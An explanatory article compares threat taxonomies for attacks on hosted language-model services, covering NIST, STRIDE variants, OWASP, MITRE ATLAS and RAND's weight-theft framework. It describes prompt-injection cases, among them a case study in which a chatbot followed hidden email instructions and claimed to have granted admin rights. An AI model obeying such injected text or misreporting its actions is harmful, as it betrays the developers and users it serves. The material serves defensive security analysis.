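# Threat taxonomies for attacks on AI model serving and deployment infrastructure

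## What a model service consists of and what a threat taxonomy does

A threat taxonomy sorts possible attacks into named categories by a stated principle. In computer security, the principle is usually the property an attack violates. An attack on confidentiality discloses information to people who have no right to it, an attack on integrity alters data or a system without permission, and an attack on availability keeps legitimate users from a service. Many schemes add a fourth category, authentication, the checking of identities. Engineers developed these categories from the 1970s onwards for shared mainframes, files and networks.

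Most users of large language models, programs that generate text in response to text, access them as a network service. Running one takes specialised chips and staff that few organisations have, so a company hosts the model and other firms send it requests and pay by use. Researchers and standards bodies have applied the old threat categories to these services. Judging how well the categories fit requires knowing what happens to a request inside such a service and what the categories were meant to do.

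### One request, from question to bill

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant on a furniture shop's website about a late sofa. The shop does not own a model. Its programmers wrote an application that passes questions to a model company through a model API, a network interface for sending paid requests to a hosted model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, divides this kind of service into five layers: the supply of the model, the serving software, the metered interface, the assembly of the context, and the output.

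The shop's application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work on: a system prompt with the shop's standing instructions, the customer's question, and retrieved documents such as the returns policy and the courier's tracking page. Software then splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tokens are the units of both computation and billing. The shop's instructions, the customer's words and the courier's page form one continuous sequence in the context, and Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism to enforce an order of priority among them.

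The application sends the context to the provider's gateway with an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account. The gateway checks the key, applies rate limits and content rules, and forwards the request to an inference server. That server has loaded a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, from the provider's weight store. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of those probabilities, for the most likely tokens. To save money, the server processes requests from several tenants (customers who share the same machines) in one batch and keeps intermediate results for prompt openings that recur. One tenant's traffic can therefore change how quickly another tenant gets an answer.

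The model's output may be a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as a search for the order in the shop's database. If it requests a search, the application runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context through the gateway again. A single question about a sofa can therefore lead to several paid requests. The gateway counts the tokens each time, and the provider bills the shop for the total. Zhou and colleagues note that this metering is also the shop's only evidence of which model ran and how much work it did.

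Zhou and colleagues name five parties involved in a model service and separately list six classes of asset, an asset being anything an owner wants protected. The table matches the assets to the parties. The entries for authors and resellers are inferences from their position in the service.

| Party | Part in the service | What it wants protected |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Hosts the model and runs the weight store, inference servers and gateway | Weights, details of the model's design, computing capacity, the model's adherence to policy |
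| Developer (the shop) | Writes the application and assembles the context | System prompt, tool definitions, stored documents, API key, budget |
| End user | Asks the questions | Questions, uploaded files, conversation history, answers |
| Author of third-party content | Writes web pages, files or tool responses that enter the context | Control over how others reuse the content |
| Reseller | Relays requests between developers and the provider | Its account with the provider, its margin, its reputation |

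A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. Zhou and colleagues count five: between the caller and the gateway, between tenants on a shared server, between differently ranked pieces of text inside the context, between the customer and the provider, and between the provider and its own suppliers of data and software. Most parties have something to protect at one boundary and are distrusted at another. For example, the provider guards its weights against the shop, but the shop has to trust the provider's token count. If the shop buys through a reseller, it also has to trust the reseller, because it cannot verify that its requests go to the advertised model. Banks and hospitals often arrange for the weights to run on machines that they control or audit, and the provider then has to worry about what happens on someone else's hardware.

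Two common kinds of attack consist of text and need no break-in. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its provider's policy forbids. In prompt injection, text with less authority overrides instructions with more. The injection is direct when the customer overrides the shop's system prompt, and indirect when someone hides instructions in content that the model processes while working for someone else, such as the courier's tracking page.

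### Where the four categories come from

Early computer protection was mostly about keeping machines running. *The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to today* (Cherdantseva and Hilton, 2012) dates the change to the 1970s, when attention moved from the computer to the information in it, and confidentiality, integrity and availability began to matter alongside reliability. The three-way division appeared in a 1972 planning study by James Anderson. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) brought it to a wide readership. That paper credits Anderson and describes three kinds of violation: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of its use, for example by crashing the system or firing a bullet into the computer.

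Some of their smaller remarks still apply to hosted models, which strangers with valid accounts query all day. Under release of information they included traffic analysis, in which an intruder sees only the pattern of use and infers content from it. They also put the unauthorized use of a proprietary program there, which is odd, since someone can run a program without learning how it works. And they warned that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

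For exact wording the usual reference is ITU's *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991), better known as Recommendation X.800. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) kept its text technically aligned with the international standard ISO 7498-2, and a catalogue page that ITU updated in December 2019 still lists the recommendation as in force. ITU defines three of the four terms as properties:

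- Confidentiality is the property that no person, entity or process without authorization can obtain the information or has it "made available or disclosed" to them.
- Data integrity is the property that data "has not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner".
- Availability is the property of being "accessible and useable upon demand by an authorized entity".

Later usage has broadened the meanings of integrity and availability. People now say a whole system has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorization and it works as intended, and they define availability as timely and reliable access. The requirement that the system work as intended goes well beyond ITU's definition of integrity, which concerns only alteration.

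ITU defines authentication as a "corroboration", either that the other party is the one claimed or that data comes from the claimed source. Unlike a property, which is a condition that holds or fails to hold, a corroboration is something a system does at a particular moment so that other conditions will hold. ITU adds that checking the other party's identity gives confidence "at the time of usage only".

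Security properties and security services partly overlap. ITU's catalogue of security services, meaning the things a network can do for its users, includes authentication, access control, data confidentiality and data integrity. Confidentiality and integrity are therefore names for both a property and the service that protects it. The catalogue has no separate service for the property of availability, and its authentication service has no corresponding property. Saltzer and Schroeder treated authentication as a technique, with the password as their example, and left it out of their list of violations. In the authentication framework published by CSA Group, a Canadian standards organisation, authentication is a security service that has meaning only within a security policy for a particular application. That policy has to settle authorization, which is the decision about what an authenticated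 party may do.

Donn Parker, an American security researcher, argued in 1998 that three properties were not enough and proposed six: confidentiality, possession or control, integrity, authenticity, availability and utility. Authenticity turns the act of authentication into a property of the information itself. Utility covers data that is intact and accessible but useless, such as an encrypted file whose owner has lost the key. Parker illustrated possession or control, the most interesting addition, with a thief who takes a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN. Until the thief opens the envelope, the PIN remains confidential, but the owner has lost control of it and the card and has good reason to contact the bank.

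Security professionals still argue about the merits of Parker's list. The distinction it draws was not new, since ITU had already listed "theft, removal or loss" and "disclosure" as separate threats in 1991. With digital goods, however, someone can take a copy and leave the owner with everything. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) uses "steal" only when the owner no longer has the thing, and "copy" otherwise. In these terms, an intruder who duplicates a weight file has copied it. The provider can still serve the model and has lost only exclusive control of it, which is not one of the three classical security properties.

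### Threats, attacks and the tests of a taxonomy

Before sorting threats, we need to distinguish vulnerabilities, threats, attacks and impacts. ITU defines a vulnerability as any weakness that someone could exploit, a threat as a potential violation of security, and an attack as an intentional threat that someone has carried out. Impact is the loss that follows. In the furniture shop example, the threat is that an outsider might spend the shop's budget. If a programmer leaves the API key in publicly visible code, that is a vulnerability. The attack is the outsider's use of the key, and the impact is the invoice, perhaps along with an assistant that stops answering because the account has reached its limit.

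Howard and Longstaff divide an attack into finer steps. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target, and obtains an unauthorized result, meaning one that the owner or administrator has not approved. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe results, whereas authentication is an action. In their scheme, an attacker who logs in with a stolen password performs the action "authenticate", because the credentials are valid, while one who finds a way around the login performs "bypass". A list that puts authentication beside the other three therefore mixes an action with results, and two people can classify the same stolen key differently without either being wrong.

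Tests of a taxonomy are meant to catch that sort of disagreement. Howard and Longstaff say the categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. In practice, this means that categories should not overlap, they should together cover everything, different people should apply them the same way, and the result should help someone make a decision, such as which defence to buy or whom to notify. This last demand is stricter than Howard and Longstaff's, which is that a taxonomy give insight into the field. They call any taxonomy an approximation and expect even a satisfactory one to fall short somewhere.

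They found that many individual attacks fall into exactly one of corruption, leakage and denial. The exceptions were intrusions that only increase the intruder's access and the use of somebody's computing resources without degrading service for others, so they added "increased access" and "theft of resources" to their own list of results. They still had reservations about sorting by result, because they thought that putting every incident into so few categories gives limited insight. Theft of computing time was a side issue in 1998, but for a business that sells computation by the token, it is a loss of the main product.

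Researchers who develop taxonomies seldom measure whether different people apply the categories the same way, but Zhou and colleagues did so for their classification of research papers. The first author coded all 120 studies, and the second independently coded a random 30. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), was highest, at 0.94, on whether a paper presents an attack, a measurement or a defence. It was lowest, at 0.71, on whether a paper tested a defence against attackers who adapt to it. The two coders were co-authors working from the same instructions, so strangers classifying messy incidents instead of papers would probably agree less.

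The same review, by Zhou and colleagues, gives up the ban on overlap to gain coverage. It uses six security goals and lets one study count under several. An attack that infers other customers' prompts from server timing, for example, can affect both the developer's secrets and the user's. The six goals include two that Zhou and colleagues could not find in taxonomies centred on the model. One is service integrity, which means that the model served and the usage billed are those the customer contracted for. The other combines availability and cost. The scheme is also useful, at least for people who fund research, because it shows how unevenly research is spread. Of the 120 studies, 44.2% concern the model's behaviour, and only 13.3% concern service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The first share may be an underestimate, since the review took only a representative sample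 of the very large literature on behaviour.

Later frameworks, including Microsoft's STRIDE and the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, have revised the list differently. A more basic question is what sort of asset the original categories suit.

### What the categories take for granted

The following argument is an interpretation of the definitions, not a finding from the literature. It concerns what must be true of an asset for each definition to clearly apply or clearly not apply. The first example is a bank's database of accounts, because the categories fit it about as well as they fit anything.

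Confidentiality depends on separating use from disclosure. A bank can process millions of balance lookups and withdrawals without showing tellers or customers its table of accounts, so it can distinguish ordinary queries from leaks. This distinction sometimes blurs even in databases. Saltzer and Schroeder mention owners who would release only the average of a file, and note that someone might still work out individual entries by statistical tests. With a model, the distinction is normally blurred, because every answer is computed from the weights and customers are paying for what the weights can do.

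Integrity requires a known correct state. An account balance is right if it equals the sum of the recorded transactions, and an auditor who doubts it can redo the sum or compare the table with last night's backup. Technical checks work the same way. The system computes a short value from the data, stores it, and later recomputes it to see whether the two match. These checks catch tampering, though they don't catch a false figure entered by an authorized clerk. They work well for a stored weight file, but not for the answer about the late sofa, because many different wordings would have been acceptable and there is no original to compare it with.

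The bank's system assumes that a sender's identity determines what a request may do. Once it has established that a request comes from a particular teller, it looks up that teller's permissions and carries out the request within them. An authenticated teller may still be dishonest, and the ITU remarked in 1991 that most known computer crime had involved insiders. But the permissions limit the damage, and the content of a transfer order cannot change who is giving it. The shop's request to the model, by contrast, carries one key and text from three sources. The gateway verifies the shop, but nobody verifies the courier's page, whose author may be able to steer a tool that acts with the shop's authority. Security engineers call a program that can be misused this way a confused deputy.

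The assumption that a denial of service shows up as an outage works for the bank but not for the furniture shop. ITU's definition of denial of service covers blocked access and the delay of time-critical operations, and users notice both. When the bank's database goes down, for example, cash machines stop working. A thousand extra queries that slow nobody down cost the bank almost nothing, so it can ignore them. The furniture shop pays for each query to its assistant, so an attacker can run up its bill with long, pointless questions without delaying answers to other customers. The shop may learn of this attack, called denial of wallet, only when the invoice arrives.

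## How AI security frameworks adapt the four categories

When researchers first applied the security categories to machine learning, they mostly studied filters, which learn from examples to separate spam from ordinary email or intrusions from ordinary network traffic. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes attacks on a network intrusion detector along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the system without affecting its training. Specificity ranges from attacks on one chosen item to attacks that seek any error. The third axis, security violation, has only two values, integrity and availability.

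Barreno and colleagues defined integrity and availability attacks by the mistakes the detector makes. In an integrity attack, the detector classifies intrusions as normal traffic. In an availability attack, it misses so many intrusions and raises so many false alarms that it becomes useless, and an administrator may switch it off. These attacks need not violate integrity or availability as ITU defines them. An attacker who finds an intrusion that the detector misses has altered no data, and a detector that raises constant false alarms may still respond promptly. Barreno and colleagues use both words to describe the quality of a system's results, and later AI taxonomies have largely kept that usage for integrity.

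The axis omits confidentiality, although Barreno and colleagues knew that attackers could learn about a system's internal state. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm and receives feedback such as "Request denied" may need only a few well-chosen probes to find the filter's decision boundary. Barreno and colleagues treated this knowledge as a way to get past the filter, which made sense for an intrusion detector because its exact decision rule matters mainly to intruders. But when a company sells access to a model, attackers can use the same kind of probing to copy its main product.

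### NIST's objectives

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2. It has separate parts for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It groups classes of attack, such as poisoning (tampering with training data or the model itself), by the objective they serve and links each class to the capability an attacker needs. Vassilev and colleagues also consider the stage of the model's life and how much the attacker knows about the system.

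For generative systems, they name four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of the model, and control of resources such as web pages that the model reads. In the furniture shop example, the customer has query access, and whoever writes the courier's tracking page controls a resource.

Three of the objectives correspond to the classical properties:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker interferes with a system to disrupt other users' "timely and reliable access to its services". For generative systems, the wording changes to timely and consistent access to outputs or functionality.
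- In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that serves the attacker's own objective.
- In a privacy compromise, restricted or proprietary information leaks from the system. It may be training data, weights or details of the architecture. For generative systems, it may also be something the model can read while working, such as a company's document store.

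The integrity definition is the furthest from ITU's. It compares a system's behaviour with its purpose, so it applies even when every stored file is intact. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made vision systems read stop signs as speed limit signs. A checksum of the model would not have detected this. The drawback of the wider definition is that someone has to decide the intended objectives. The model company, the shop and the shop's customer may each want something different from the same assistant, and the definition does not specify whose intentions count.

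Vassilev and colleagues say they use "privacy" where security engineers would use "confidentiality" because it is already the usual term in adversarial machine learning. Researchers in that field apply it both to attacks that extract a model's weights or architecture and to attacks that expose its training data. Confidentiality in the classical sense is also too narrow for technical reasons, because a finished model may still reveal some of its training data in its answers even if the developer used cryptography to keep that data secret throughout training.

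The drawback is that one heading now covers a patient's medical record and a company's trade secret, which need different defences. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically guarantees a limit on how much a system's outputs can reveal about any single training record. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. They distinguish data privacy attacks from model privacy attacks only at the next level down.

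Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth objective, misuse, which means deliberately getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. These restrictions include system prompts and the training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Vassilev and colleagues do not specify which uses count as misuse, because the techniques for getting around the restrictions are often the same whatever the attacker's eventual aim. The category predates the 2025 edition. Cisco, which employs two of the co-authors, describes the earlier edition as having the three objectives plus misuse for generative AI. Researchers still dispute whether jailbreaks need their own category.

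Authentication is not an objective in this scheme. Identity verification appears only among the defences, as a measure that can help a provider monitor abusive users more effectively.

Vassilev and colleagues also limit their scheme to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and they leave attacks on the platforms that host models to traditional security taxonomies. The scheme therefore covers reconstructing part of a model's weights from its answers but not copying the weight file from a badly protected store, although the provider may lose much more from the copying.

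Shared inference servers are a borderline case. Vassilev and colleagues discuss side channels, which leak information through how a system runs, as a means of model extraction, but their index has no entry for a tenant who uses response times to infer another tenant's prompts. A provider that wants to cover its whole service has to combine this taxonomy with a conventional one and check for attacks that both omit.

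### What the NIST index includes and omits

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack class an identifier. Vassilev told an audience that the index would let people refer to attacks precisely and help companies build products that check compliance. These intended uses make the index's arrangement important.

In the generative part of the index, prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under all four objectives. Indirect prompt injection has its own identifier and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Both repeat because the objectives describe what an attacker wants, and prompt injection is a means of getting it. An attacker can use injected text to request anything the application is able to do. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction on the courier's page telling the shop's assistant to complete a long, pointless task before answering, to misstate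 the returns policy, or to send the customer's address to an outside server.

Vassilev and colleagues accept this overlap and list some attack classes under several objectives. The objectives can still be mutually exclusive, as Howard and Longstaff require, but the attacks filed under them are not. If an incident report mentions only "prompt injection", readers cannot tell what the victim lost, and engineers who read only "privacy compromise" do not know whether to look at the prompts, the training data or the tools.

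The omissions are harder to justify. The index lists model extraction and energy-latency attacks, which use specially made inputs to drive up a model's energy use or response time, only under predictive AI. Both also threaten generative systems. Elsewhere in the document, Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers used queries to extract part of the weights of commercial language models, and their diagram of attacks on generative AI includes both model extraction and increased computation. They also describe injected instructions that make a model carry out time-consuming tasks, an attack they label NISTAML.017, which is missing from the index.

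So the gaps reflect how the index was compiled more than any view that generative systems are safe from these attacks. They still matter for software built on the index, since a compliance tool that relied on it alone would not check whether a language model's API leaks its weights.

In June 2025, NIST added a note to its catalogue entry for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The note reported an error on page x, where the index begins, and pointed to potential changes in a future revision. NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition was still current in autumn 2026.

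The index also has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which covers a route into the system rather than an objective. An attacker who offers a maliciously built model for others to use may want to corrupt its answers, leak data or disable safeguards.

Some reviews of the field label threats by the three classical categories and record the AI-specific detail separately. For *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) collected 198 papers and gave each threat to systems built on language models an identifier beginning with A, C or I, for availability, confidentiality or integrity. They also rated each threat's severity and recorded which kinds of system it affects, such as chatbots, agents or applications that retrieve documents. These details are probably more useful than the letter to a company choosing defences.

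### STRIDE and its versions for AI

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999 to help software developers, starts from the design of a particular system. An analyst diagrams the system's components and the data flows between them, marks the trust boundaries, and asks at each point which of six threats could occur. The threats' initials form the name. STRIDE therefore classifies possible threats to individual components or data flows.

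*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) redefines each of the six STRIDE threats for AI systems. The table lists each new definition beside the property that the threat violates in ordinary STRIDE.

| Threat type | Property violated | Version for AI in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A service poses as a trusted model API and collects users' prompts |
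| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker poisons the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (nobody can credibly deny an action) | Missing records make it impossible to trace an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Repeated queries reconstruct private training data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Costly inputs exhaust computing resources |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A user gets around the model's safety training |

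Unlike NIST's objectives, the original six include separate threats to authentication and authorization. This distinction suits model services, where many attacks come from parties with valid accounts. For example, a customer of the furniture shop who gets the assistant to open somebody else's order has bypassed authorization without impersonating anyone.

In ordinary software, tampering means changing code or data without permission. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz extend it to the "statistical contamination" of training data, such as hidden triggers that cause wrong classifications. This extension is reasonable, but it departs from the idea of an unauthorized change. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who could buy web domains that a public dataset points to and replace the content there. These attackers would own the domains, so they would be entitled to change the pages, and the model's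 developer would download the poisoned content voluntarily. A conventional integrity check can catch this attack if the dataset's publisher has supplied cryptographic hashes (short values computed from the original files), but it cannot catch content that was already malicious when the publisher first collected it.

The new definition also excludes some forms of tampering. Poisoning happens before a model goes into service and, in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's account, permanently changes its behaviour. A reseller who alters a single answer on its way to the customer, or reports a false token count, has tampered in the ordinary sense but has not poisoned the model. An analyst who replaced the original threats with the AI column could overlook both, so it is safer to use the column as a supplement.

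Elevation of privilege changes even more. In ordinary software, it means gaining permissions, for instance by turning a guest account into an administrator's. For AI systems, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz equate it with getting around a model's safety training, and their example is a prompt that makes a model write forbidden content. That prompt changes the text the model produces, but the user's account and access to files stay the same. The comparison is an analogy that works if one regards a refusal policy as a set of permissions.

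Their own case study shows a closer fit. They built a chatbot on Llama-3-8b, an open-weight language model, to answer questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. One email contained hidden instructions to grant its sender administrator rights and print the user database, and the chatbot replied that it had done so. If a chatbot has the tools to carry out such commands, this is elevation of privilege in the traditional sense, as well as information disclosure. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put it under the same heading as the forbidden-content prompt, although a strict permission system would stop the email attack but would not keep the chatbot from producing forbidden text.

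The researchers tested the chatbot with 50 hostile prompts, each used three times, and reported that the attacks succeeded in 80% of trials. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put the emails between explicit delimiters, the rate fell to 15%. Some results for individual attack types must be rounded, since 30 trials cannot produce exactly 85%. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content, so the figure does not measure how often anyone gained rights.

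The experiment measures how two defences affect one chatbot. It does not test whether different analysts would sort threats into the six types in the same way, which matters more for a taxonomy. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge a related problem, that their risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. They calculate each score by multiplying likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5, and leave a study with several assessors for later.

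Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani had already used the name STRIDE-AI in 2021 for a method that starts with the assets of a machine learning project, such as datasets and trained models, and identifies how each could fail before assigning a STRIDE threat. This approach suits a team that is building a model, but a shop that rents one has no access to most of those assets.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six original STRIDE threats and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, unsafe tool use, corruption of an agent's memory or context, and subversion of its reasoning. The addition avoids stretching the old terms, but it means that the original threats are classified by what goes wrong and the new one by the kind of system in which it goes wrong. If a malicious web page makes an agent send out customer records, for example,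 the attack belongs under both A and information disclosure.

Bandara and colleagues built a tool that applies the seven categories automatically. Several image-reading models examine a diagram of the system, and another language model reconciles their findings. The researchers trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with labelled threats. This training can make the models reproduce the labels consistently, but it is not evidence that the seventh category helps human analysts find threats they would otherwise miss.

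### Weaknesses, techniques and service goals

A company reviewing an application before launch may want to know about common mistakes more than attackers' objectives. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of ten major risks for this purpose. Its 2025 list for language model applications begins with prompt injection and includes sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, system prompt leakage and excessive agency. Excessive agency is a design weakness, present before any attack, in which an application gives a model more tools or permissions than its job requires.

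The entries therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the security properties. As Zhou and colleagues note, the last item on the list, unbounded consumption, covers both denial of wallet and the copying of a model through its API. The first attacks the customer's budget and the second attacks the secrecy of the provider's model, but both may result from the same missing limit on queries. Grouping them is useful to the engineer who has to set that limit, but less useful to someone counting how often models are copied.

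In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications, in which a model plans and carries out actions with tools. The first three entries are agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, and the abuse of identity and privileges. The third combines authentication and authorization, which STRIDE keeps apart. Combining them is practical because an agent often works with credentials delegated by a person or another program, and an attacker who controls the agent can use those credentials without stealing them.

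MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped by stage of attack, from gathering information about a target to causing damage. The ATLAS techniques that Zhou and colleagues cite include prompt injection, jailbreaking, exfiltration through an inference API, and cost harvesting, which means running up the victim's costs. Each entry describes one action, so a single incident usually involves several entries in sequence.

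That makes ATLAS useful for reconstructing what an attacker did and deciding where someone could have noticed, but less useful for determining what the victim lost. An investigator needs to know both the actions and the results, which Howard and Longstaff treat as separate categories. MITRE keeps revising the catalogue, so an identifier such as AML.T0034 (cost harvesting) is a safer reference than a technique's current name.

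Zhou and colleagues start from the parties to a model service and what each is entitled to expect. They also sort attacks into classes, but they describe each class by the security goal it violates, the adversary who carries it out, the access required and the trust boundary crossed. The table lists their six security goals.

| Goal | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Weights, architecture, model identity and system prompts stay secret beyond what the interface is meant to reveal | A user extracts part of the weights |
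| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, outputs, context and training data stay hidden from unauthorized parties, including the provider where necessary | A tenant infers another tenant's prompt from timing |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows the provider's policy and ranks the developer's and user's instructions correctly | A jailbreak or prompt injection |
| Service integrity | The model served and the usage billed match the contract, and model files run no hidden code | A provider substitutes a cheaper model |
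| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and costs stay within bounds under hostile inputs | A prompt causes extremely long output |
| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and models to their source and audit the model's behaviour | Someone removes or forges a watermark |

Zhou and colleagues split confidentiality by owner, separating the provider's weights from the user's questions. This solves a problem with NIST's single "privacy" heading, which groups the two together although they belong to different people and leak in different ways. They also divide integrity into behavioural integrity, which concerns how the model behaves, and service integrity, which concerns whether the customer gets the contracted service. They express service integrity as a formula that compares the served model's outputs with those of the promised model and the bill with the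 tokens used. They put jailbreaks under behavioural integrity, whereas NIST has a separate misuse objective. Their framework does not include authentication or authorization as goals.

Six kinds of adversary are listed alongside the goals: users who can only send queries, customers who can retrain a model with their own data, people who write content that enters the context, observers of side channels, dishonest providers or resellers, and attackers in the supply chain. The kind of adversary affects which defenses work. A user can raise costs by sending long or awkward prompts, while someone who writes a web page can raise them by planting a difficult puzzle that the model tries to solve whenever somebody asks about the page. Both attacks violate the cost goal, but blocking an abusive account stops only the user's attack.

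Zhou and colleagues claim that model-centred taxonomies lack two of these goals. If that claim covers AI security frameworks generally, it is too strong for availability and cost. Zhou and colleagues themselves report that OWASP lists unbounded consumption and MITRE lists cost harvesting. NIST also counts attacks that waste computation as availability attacks, although it defines availability by access to the service, not by cost.

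The claim holds up better for service integrity. OWASP and MITRE cover one part of it, malicious files from suppliers, but not a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model. NIST's integrity definition does not easily fit this case either, because it describes an attacker who forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives, and a provider that substitutes a cheaper model is running its own system as it intends. Zhou and colleagues trace the gap to the assumption, in most research on model security, that the provider can be trusted.

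## Confidentiality of model weights and model capabilities

A model company sells answers computed from the weights it wants to keep secret, whereas a bank can let customers use its accounts database without disclosing it. The category of confidentiality fits some attacks on models better than others. Attackers can copy the weight file, reconstruct part of it from numbers that the API returns, or use the answers to train their own models.

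### Theft of the weight file

Stealing a copy of a model's weights violates confidentiality in the ordinary sense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, presents a threat model for such theft. It draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine groups.

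| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software that the victim has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in a protocol |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction, distillation |
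| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these vectors threaten any company with secrets. Extraction and distillation are different because neither involves access to the stored file. RAND includes them because it covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. That scope suits a security team that wants to know every way it could lose a model, but the loss differs from case to case, which matters for classification.

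RAND also sorts attackers into five operational capacities, each able to do everything the weaker ones can. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, Irregular, describes a range from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced state operations. For each capacity and attack vector, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against a technology company with ordinary security. Eight vectors are probably infeasible for the three weaker capacities but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. Each capacity has a corresponding security level, so a company at level 3 should withstand attackers up to the third capacity.

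The ratings summarise expert opinion, and RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of the experts' views, not as averages. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about what states can do. They agreed mainly that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific vectors were.

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. To run a stolen model, a thief also needs suitable chips and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

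The size of model weights helps the defender. Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or 13 minutes on a line a hundred times faster. If the provider limits outgoing traffic from its weight store to one megabit a second, copying takes three months, leaving time to notice the theft. RAND puts frontier models in the range of terabytes and regards their size as an aid to monitoring. But size only slows theft over a network. An employee can still walk out with a storage drive, and the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

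Once a copy of the weights has leaked, the provider cannot revoke it. A stolen password works only because a server checks it against a record, so the owner can disable it by changing the record. The owner can replace a leaked API key or PIN in the same way. Weights don't depend on such a check, and any sufficiently powerful computer can run them without contacting the provider. Improving the security of the weight store after a theft only protects against later thefts. Encryption helps if the thief gets the file without the key, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, may make the unencrypted weights harder to reach, but neither helps once an unencrypted copy has leaked.

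The provider also can't see requests to a leaked copy, close the user's account or filter the answers. By 2024, RAND counted at least one and arguably two leading models that had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A leaked model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, but it keeps any dangerous capabilities it had. The classical confidentiality category covers both leaked passwords and leaked weights without showing that only the password leak can be repaired, which is probably what the owner most needs to know.

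RAND has since extended its scheme to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, which are even harder to keep secret than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2024 framework, calls its levels weight security levels, and adds five insight security levels and a list of 44 attack vectors. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns a few such techniques can save a lot of computation.

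An insight may be short enough to explain over lunch, so the 22 hours of copying time do not protect it. It also exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, because researchers must know a technique to use it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The main defence is compartmentalization, limiting how many people and machines have all the information. The lower security levels consist mostly of good ordinary practice, but the top two may involve isolated, shielded facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Protecting the insights still requires some protection of the weights, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

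### Reconstructing weights from the API's numbers

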